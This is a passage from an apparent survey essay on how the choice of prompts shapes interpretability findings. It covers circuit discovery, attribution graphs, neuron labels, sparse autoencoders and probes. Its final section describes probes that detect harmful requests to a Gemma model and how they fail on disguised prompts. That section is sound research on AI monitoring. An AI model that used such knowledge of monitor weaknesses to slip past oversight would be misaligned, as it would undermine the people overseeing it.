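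These labels were poor guides to what the parts do. Only one or two neurons per model supported the correct answer reliably enough to count as its core. Some of the other parts had no effect and others worked against the answer, even though their labels looked just as relevant. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron in the last layers lowered the combined score for correct answers by 5.7 in the normal model. When the researchers pushed the core signal far past its opposite value, the same neuron, with the same weights, raised the score by 8.7.

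The weights did contain information about connection strength. The magnitude of γ tended to be larger for parts whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction in which the core neurons write, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment doesn't give the sign of γ, so we can't use it to distinguish parts that support the core from parts that oppose it.

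The copying test that Wang and colleagues applied to the Name Movers has a similar limit. It shows which token a head would promote if it attended to a name, but whether the head does attend to it depends on the prompt. Weights are like a DNA sequence in this way. The sequence doesn't change with the environment, but its effect on the trait can.

### Graphs for a single prompt

Another way to avoid dependence on the mix of prompts is to study one prompt at a time. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influence one another and the output on a chosen prompt. The method has four main steps:

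1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that imitates their output using features, which are patterns of activity meant to be easier to interpret than neurons.
2. Run the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take on it. The connections between features are then linear.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
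4. Remove the connections that barely affect the output.

The graph isn't averaged over prompts, so changing how common different prompts are can't change it. Because its connections are linear, the contributions add up, like the bricks laid by Lewontin's two bricklayers.

But this additivity comes from the values the method fixed, which would be different on another prompt. The interactions are still there in the model. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, since it takes the attention weights as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to partly explain attention patterns.

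Anthropic's researchers say these graphs trace only part of the computation on a specific prompt. They use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the model. That is a sensible use. One graph may show, for example, whether a model reached an answer by recalling a fact or by copying it from the prompt. Lewontin accepted in principle questions like this, about which of two alternative causes lies behind a case. He objected to dividing a result among causes that work together.

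A graph describes in detail the mechanism a network uses on one prompt. It is comparable to one entry in a genotype's norm of reaction, the range of phenotypes that the genotype produces across environments. To claim that the same mechanism operates on other prompts, researchers need graphs or interventions for those prompts too.

Part of Lewontin's argument therefore still applies to claims about mechanisms. Changing the mix of prompts doesn't make such a claim false, but each claim has been checked only on a certain range of inputs, and the component may do something else outside that range.

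### New inputs and new models

Applying a finding to new inputs is like changing an organism's environment while keeping its genotype, whereas applying it to a new model is like changing the genotype. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) is mainly about applying findings to new models. Trott treats each model as one member of a population of possible models that differ in architecture, initial weights and training data. In a footnote, Trott mentions prompts as another possible source of variation.

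It isn't obvious what a finding about one model would even mean for another. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this in a retrained copy. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond:

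- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in similar layers.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott studied when and where heads that attend to the previous token form, using nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with a different random starting point for each version. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position was less predictable, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, without intervening on them, so the study doesn't establish that they have the same function in every model.

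This experiment always used the same ten English stories, and the heads behaved very similarly from story to story. That is some evidence that the result holds for other English prose, but it is not evidence about code or deliberately unusual prompts. Most circuit studies do the opposite, using one model and varying the prompts within a narrow template.

Showing that a finding holds across prompts does little to show that it holds across models, and the reverse is also true. A circuit could work the same way on every prompt in one model and be absent from the next. He and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 small with its retrained copies suggests that this can happen to some extent. A mechanism could also appear in every model on a standard dataset and fail in all of them on unfamiliar prompts. A company that deploys a single model can ignore whether a finding holds in other models until it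 trains a new one, but its users will send new prompts from the first day.

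## Why circuits differ when the prompts differ

Two researchers can study the same task in the same model and find different circuits because they used different prompts. There are four possible explanations:

1. The difference is noise. Attribution scores are averages over a limited number of prompts, so a second sample from the same source would also have given a different circuit.
2. The two datasets contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions.
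3. The model uses different mechanisms on the two sets of prompts.
4. The model uses one mechanism throughout, but several circuits reproduce it about equally well, and small differences in the data determine which one the search finds.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the search on new prompts from the same source | Circuits from one source differ as much as circuits from two sources |
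| Different proportions | Give both datasets the same proportions and repeat the search | The difference disappears |
| Different mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other dataset's prompts | The circuits do much worse there |
| Equivalent circuits | Run each circuit on the other dataset's prompts | The circuits do about equally well, even though their edges differ |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Noise may decide which of several equivalent circuits a search finds, for example.

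Many studies compare circuits only by their edges, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two 100-edge circuits share 80 edges, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. A low index is consistent with all four explanations.

### Noise in the scores

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much an edge's importance varies between prompts of the same kind. They calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects faster, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

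Some of this variation is real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another, but the variation still makes the average uncertain. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and an average over 1,000 has one of about 3%. The circuit will include the strongest edges anyway, but edges near the cutoff will move in and out as the sample of prompts changes.

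Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by repeating the circuit search many times with EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' version of edge attribution patching. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, and making a verb agree with its subject.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap of the circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
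|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset from the same general source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The order of these results is odd, because a new dataset also brings sampling noise and so should change the circuit at least as much as resampling the old one does. The rows probably differ in something besides the source of the prompts. For one, the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement task. The table is good evidence that circuits are unstable, but not that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

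Many of the circuits also matched the full model poorly. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they disagreed with it on 69 to 82% of prompts, depending on the settings. When two circuits both fail to reproduce a behaviour, the difference between them tells us little about how the model produces it. The researchers say that instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit, even with unlimited data, but doesn't prove it. They recommend that studies report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

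A better estimate can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG moves the input from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in equal steps and averages the slopes, as if the edge's activation also changed by equal amounts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out this flaw and proposes CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the change in activation during its own step. Suppose the activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, while the slope is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 10, by the average slope, 0.5, and gives a score of 5, while CEAP gives 9.

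Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful. Some of the instability therefore came from the scoring method rather than the model.

They also explain why faithfulness can vary wildly from prompt to prompt. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, where f is the faithfulness score, so 0 is perfect. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 as they added more edges. This happened because f is the change in the circuit's output between the counterfactual and clean prompts, divided by the same change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, f is 21 and unfaithfulness is 20. If the changes are 0.50 and 0.70, the gap is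 still 0.20, but unfaithfulness is only 0.4.

The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model's output barely changed, but the gap before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this variation largely harmless. A wide spread of single-prompt scores is not by itself a sign that the model handles those prompts differently.

### Different proportions of the same prompts

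Changing the proportions of different prompts can change which edges a circuit includes, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose edge A scores 1.0 on short lists and 0.1 on long ones, edge B scores 0.2 and 0.8, and the circuit can include only one of them. If 10% of the lists are long, A averages 0.91 and B averages 0.26, so the search keeps A. If 90% are long, A averages 0.19 and B averages 0.74, so it keeps B. The choice switches when about 53% of the lists are long. Making the two circuits agree requires matching the proportions, since more data with the same proportions would give the same averages.

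Matching the proportions doesn't reveal whether the resulting circuit combines several mechanisms, however. Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and the questions about which object is in which box (known as entity binding). They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that contained the top 5% of edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
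|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mixed dataset worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the one for addition, 55% were only in the one for entity binding, and 2% were in neither. So the mixed circuit was mostly the two single-task circuits combined, which no one could have told from its high scores. Such a circuit could also lack a rare mechanism, like the component in the earlier trigger example.

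One solution is to group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues cluster them by which edges score highly on each prompt, then look for a circuit in each cluster. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, this gave seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task.

Clustering was less reliable within a single task. Rai and colleagues tried it on seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed on each other's prompts. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the clusters' circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four. Random groups' circuits did so in two. When at least one variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

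### Different mechanisms within one task

To look for different mechanisms within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure only if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than chance in the test prompts could explain. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models:

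| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two failed on three, possibly just because the longer sum needs an extra step. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect one task.

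The test for chance is also incomplete. It accounts for the random choice of the 200 test prompts but not of the 600 prompts that produced the circuit, so some small failures may still be noise. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the largest failure, the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 between questions about the first object and questions about the eighth. The circuits changed gradually with position. Those for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth by 0.41. We would expect this if the model combined several mechanisms and relied on them to different degrees at different positions. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms for this task.

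The edge overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would work on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts altogether. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for one prompt in four steps:

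1. Choose an attention head and a token it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output into the directions that the head's weights respond to.
3. Remove the most influential pieces until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that directed its attention.
4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that produced those signals.

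Circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same head received different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the indirect object. When they translated the task into other languages, the model used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language. Circuits with the same components can therefore work differently.

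These prompts keep the basic IOI rule of discarding the repeated name, which Nainani and colleagues' variants break by repeating the indirect object. The evidence from the signals is also limited, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether a short description fitted them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on another.

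Templates also mattered in the agreement task. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise can't easily explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within groups. Equivalent circuits could explain it, but one case suggests a difference in function. When the researchers took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, it pushed the model towards singular verbs.

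If different mechanisms limit what a model can do, differences between circuits should predict where it fails. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored every edge on each type. Two types counted as similar if the rank correlation between their scores was at least 0.6. The types formed about five groups, including one in which the first operand was longer and one in which the second was.

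The number of groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and most groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. But the groups also matched differences in accuracy. For the same two lengths, the model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model with one general method for addition should do equally well in both orders.

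Sun also reports that similar circuits across subtasks predict generalisation on Boolean expressions and questions about sports, and that asking the model to reason step by step can make circuits more stable. The direction of cause and effect is unclear. When a model often gets a type of problem wrong, it produces less correct behaviour to attribute to its edges, so poor performance could itself change the edges' scores.

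### Different circuits for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the strongest evidence that a circuit can vary with the inputs while the computation stays the same. In its main task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model must copy the target as the next word. The same rule applies to any words, so the researchers could change how common the words were without changing the task.

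They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew from all four bands. For each condition, they generated three sets of prompts and searched for a circuit on each set. Repeating this for five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests each edge and removes it if replacing it barely changes the output.

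Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, which made them look specialised, but circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385. Across the five models, the difference between these two averages was statistically reliable but small, from 0.013 to 0.032.

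The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences affected what the circuits did:

- They took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. The same number of random edges added only 1 point.
- They kept only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
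- They replaced the model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

The third test doesn't rely on any circuit, so flaws in the search can't explain its result. The second test also shows why a strict comparison of edges can mislead. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of performance. If a model has several usable routes and each search keeps different ones, few edges will appear in every circuit.

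Some results fit the pattern less well. In the largest model, circuits found on rare words had 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words had only 71.7% accuracy on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which had more edges. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation, because circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. The model's prediction also settled later when it copied a rare word, 78 to 90% of the way through its layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common words.

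### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Finding no specialisation is weak evidence against it if the tests would have missed it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore trained ten small transformers on a task that needs two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a table it had memorised.

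Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired the memorised answers but not copying. This confirmed, before any search for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The usual procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. This control makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing.

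The conclusion rests on one family of models, two simple tasks and one way of varying the inputs. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that the study could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so these tests could miss cases where the model used the same edge at different positions for common and rare words. They could also miss specialisation within a component. The control models were small and had cleanly separated routes, whereas large models may combine competing mechanisms in ways that are harder to detect.

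### Components and neurons

How much circuits differ between prompts also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, on six tasks in five models. For each prompt, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected on at least half of that task's prompts.

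| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a single prompt's circuit that was also in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task when ablating its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. Ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The model may need these components for almost everything, so finding the same components on every prompt is weak evidence that the task has a single mechanism.

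By contrast, ablating neuron circuits mostly affected their own task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The study didn't try to determine whether this was due to noise, equivalent circuits or different mechanisms. It also tested circuits made of learned features in one model, and these behaved much like neuron circuits.

### Where the studies disagree

The results on rewording seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, while Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates. Differences in study design explain much of the gap. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt. The near-zero overlap also came from the agreement task, which Méloux and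 colleagues didn't paraphrase.

A more important conflict is that Rai and colleagues' circuits often failed on other variants of a task, while those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly worked. The papers varied their prompts in different ways, which probably explains most of the conflict. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, whereas asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require the model to find the answer differently. Rai and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Their sequence completion task is also a form of copying, and in all nine pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other.

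The measures differ too. Rai and colleagues used the logit difference, while the copying study used accuracy, which measures only whether the right word ranks first. If a circuit still ranks the right word first but by a smaller margin, its logit difference falls while its accuracy stays the same, so the same circuit could pass the accuracy test and fail the other.

Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit also raises a possible objection to the copying study. A circuit that works on both common and rare words might contain a separate mechanism for each. This is unlikely for the circuits found on a single band, because a search that used only rare words would not have selected for edges that matter only for common ones.

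The search method can affect a circuit's edges more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits of heads and MLP layers found by two methods on the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those found by one of the methods on different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Conclusions from running circuits on each other's prompts seem more robust. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* replaced ACDC with EAP-IG, the overlap between the two methods' edges was only 0.28 to 0.60, but circuits still had no consistent advantage on their own band. The largest advantage in any setting was 4.6 percentage points.

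A circuit could also appear to work on new prompts because of edges that the search never selected. When running a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in it. In the copying study, doing this raised the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

These results weaken the most pessimistic conclusion in this literature. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* states that it is impossible to find one circuit that explains a model's behaviour on a whole task, because a task can appear in countless templates. The full paper calls this goal infeasible in one place but says it may be unattainable in another. Finding different edges for different templates doesn't prove that the goal is impossible, because a shared core may work on all of them, as it did for common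 and rare words. The failures in IOI and entity binding are better evidence, but they show only that particular circuits don't cover particular variants.

Wu et al. and Rai et al. both suggest grouping prompts by how the model processes them instead of by what people consider a task. A circuit would then apply to one group. Neither team has a reliable way to tell which group a new prompt belongs to.

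## Features and probes fitted to one dataset

An attention head or an edge exists in a network whatever prompts a researcher uses, even though its score depends on them. Many other interpretability tools describe a network in units that don't exist until somebody fits them to a dataset. The choice of inputs then affects the units themselves as well as their scores. Five kinds of tool are common:

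- Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Researchers usually keep the first few and drop the rest.
- Clustering sorts activations into groups, so that a researcher can replace each activation with the centre of its group.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a long list of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.
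- A transcoder also learns sparse features, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. Most probes are linear. They score an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers, and the weights define a direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b. In the dataset used for fitting, a has a variance of 9.9 and b has a variance of 0.1. The first principal component is then a alone, and it keeps 99% of the variance. On inputs where b also has a variance of 9.9, the same component keeps only half. Even on the original data, b could still be important, because later layers might multiply it by a large weight.

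### Simplified copies of a small transformer

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested such tools on a task where they controlled the inputs. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and up to 10 brackets could be open at once. The model had to predict which type of bracket would close next.

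The trained models worked much like an algorithm that people had written by hand. The first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. To do this, its attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head in three alternative ways. The first reduced the keys and queries to a few dimensions, using a method closely related to principal component analysis on 1,000 training sequences. The second replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre, also computed from training sequences. The third, one-hot attention, put all the head's attention on the highest-scoring position, which requires no data.

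| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original model | Model with four-dimensional keys and queries | Model with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with other bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always makes the same prediction | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Often makes a different prediction | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Matches less well than on familiar structures | Slightly more accurate than the original |

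Somebody who studied only the four-dimensional version would expect the model to fail on new structures, but the model handles these almost perfectly. One-hot attention would instead lead them to expect correct answers on deep sequences where the model makes mistakes. Both errors matter for safety, because people who underestimate a model can miss a dangerous ability, and people who overestimate it can miss a failure.

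The errors have different causes. The compressed keys and queries preserve coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is often enough on familiar sequences. An eight-dimensional version made mistakes similar to the original's at shallow depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it did poorly in some cases that the original got right. One-hot attention removes the model's attention to all but one position. On deep sequences, attention to those other positions can cause a wrong answer even when the model attends most to the right bracket.

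A simplification can fail on new inputs even if it isn't fitted to data, as one-hot attention does. Fitting the other simplifications to more varied sequences might reduce their errors. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little of the variance, so principal component analysis could drop it even if the dataset includes it.

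They found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one head at a time. The simplified and original models agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

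All these models are small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger errors than simplifying one head. The same problem arises in neuroscience. Friedman and colleagues note that some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and that neuroscientists could not have discovered this behavior with the simple bars and grids they once used as stimuli.

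### Labels for neurons

Researchers often label a neuron by finding the inputs in some corpus that activate it most and identifying what those inputs have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for the language model BERT with several corpora and got different labels for the same neuron. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling out or passing small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

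Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that ranked highest along a random direction, or randomly drawn sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random draws. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the pattern. Neurons also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

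Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one corpus therefore tend to be close together and alike, and the furthest sentences in another corpus come from a different part of the space. The researchers call a concept global if it becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, and dataset-level if it does so only in one corpus's region. In 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less common within a single corpus as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

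Some kinds of neuron may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token. The prompts that most strongly activated them came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if its highest activations occurred only in one kind of text.

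In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revived the debate about neurons by arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of them are understandable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

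This doesn't directly contradict the BERT result, because the two studies use "neuron" differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, while Cammarata studied the units inside MLP layers. In both senses, a neuron's main function is the one that accounts for most of its activity on some set of inputs. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

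The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using a corpus of 10 billion tokens. It found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, and it describes what they do in those ranges. But which activations fall in those ranges depends on the corpus. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. If 99 of every 100 of its strong activations in a general corpus concerned Colorado, that would be its main role there, but its main role in a collection of storm reports could involve tornadoes, even though its weights would be the same.

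Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any given neuron's topic. In a better test, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the corpus, though it can't reveal undescribed inputs that also activate the neuron.

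For each token, they also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from the parts of the MLP layers that the model had selected for it, and the model's average loss rose by only 2.9%. This is an average over text, so the loss could have risen much more on rare inputs. The percentage that can be removed also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token increased about twentyfold.

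testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to Goodfire by asking which prompts and documents its conclusions came from. The post proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are reasonable requests, because interpretability is supposed to help predict behaviour in situations that developers haven't seen.

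Labelling a neuron by its output avoids part of the problem, because the direction in which it writes doesn't depend on the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A list of the inputs that activate it would suggest two unrelated functions, but its contribution is the same for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure still comes from a sample of inputs, and knowing a neuron's output direction isn't enough to predict which new prompts will activate it.

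Neurons also have the advantage that nobody needs a dataset to create them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. However, using neurons seems to sacrifice some accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also needed data to select the neurons, because they relied partly on the passages that activated them most.

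### Sparse autoencoders

In its ideal form, training an SAE minimises

E[‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)]

Here h is an activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the penalty for using another feature. The loss is averaged over the training data, so omitting a rare concept hardly changes the average, just as omitting the component behind a rare trigger hardly changed a circuit's score. An SAE with a limited number of features will usually achieve a lower loss by using them for common concepts, even if a safety researcher wants to find a rare one.

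Developers have found that the training data affects which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* tried several combinations of datasets for an SAE on Llama-3-8B and found that a dataset of chat conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would help a probe work on new inputs. This was plausible because, if the features match concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful user requests to a Gemma 2 model, using about 4,000 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including some that disguised the request in ways absent from the training data.

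| Probe | Same kinds of prompt as in training | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |

The original SAEs were trained on general text that included no conversations with model replies. Training them further on such conversations improved the SAE probes on new kinds of prompt but closed only about half the gap with the linear probe, so the SAEs' training data explains only part of the failure. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

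The SAEs also helped the researchers notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The researchers then removed these differences, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

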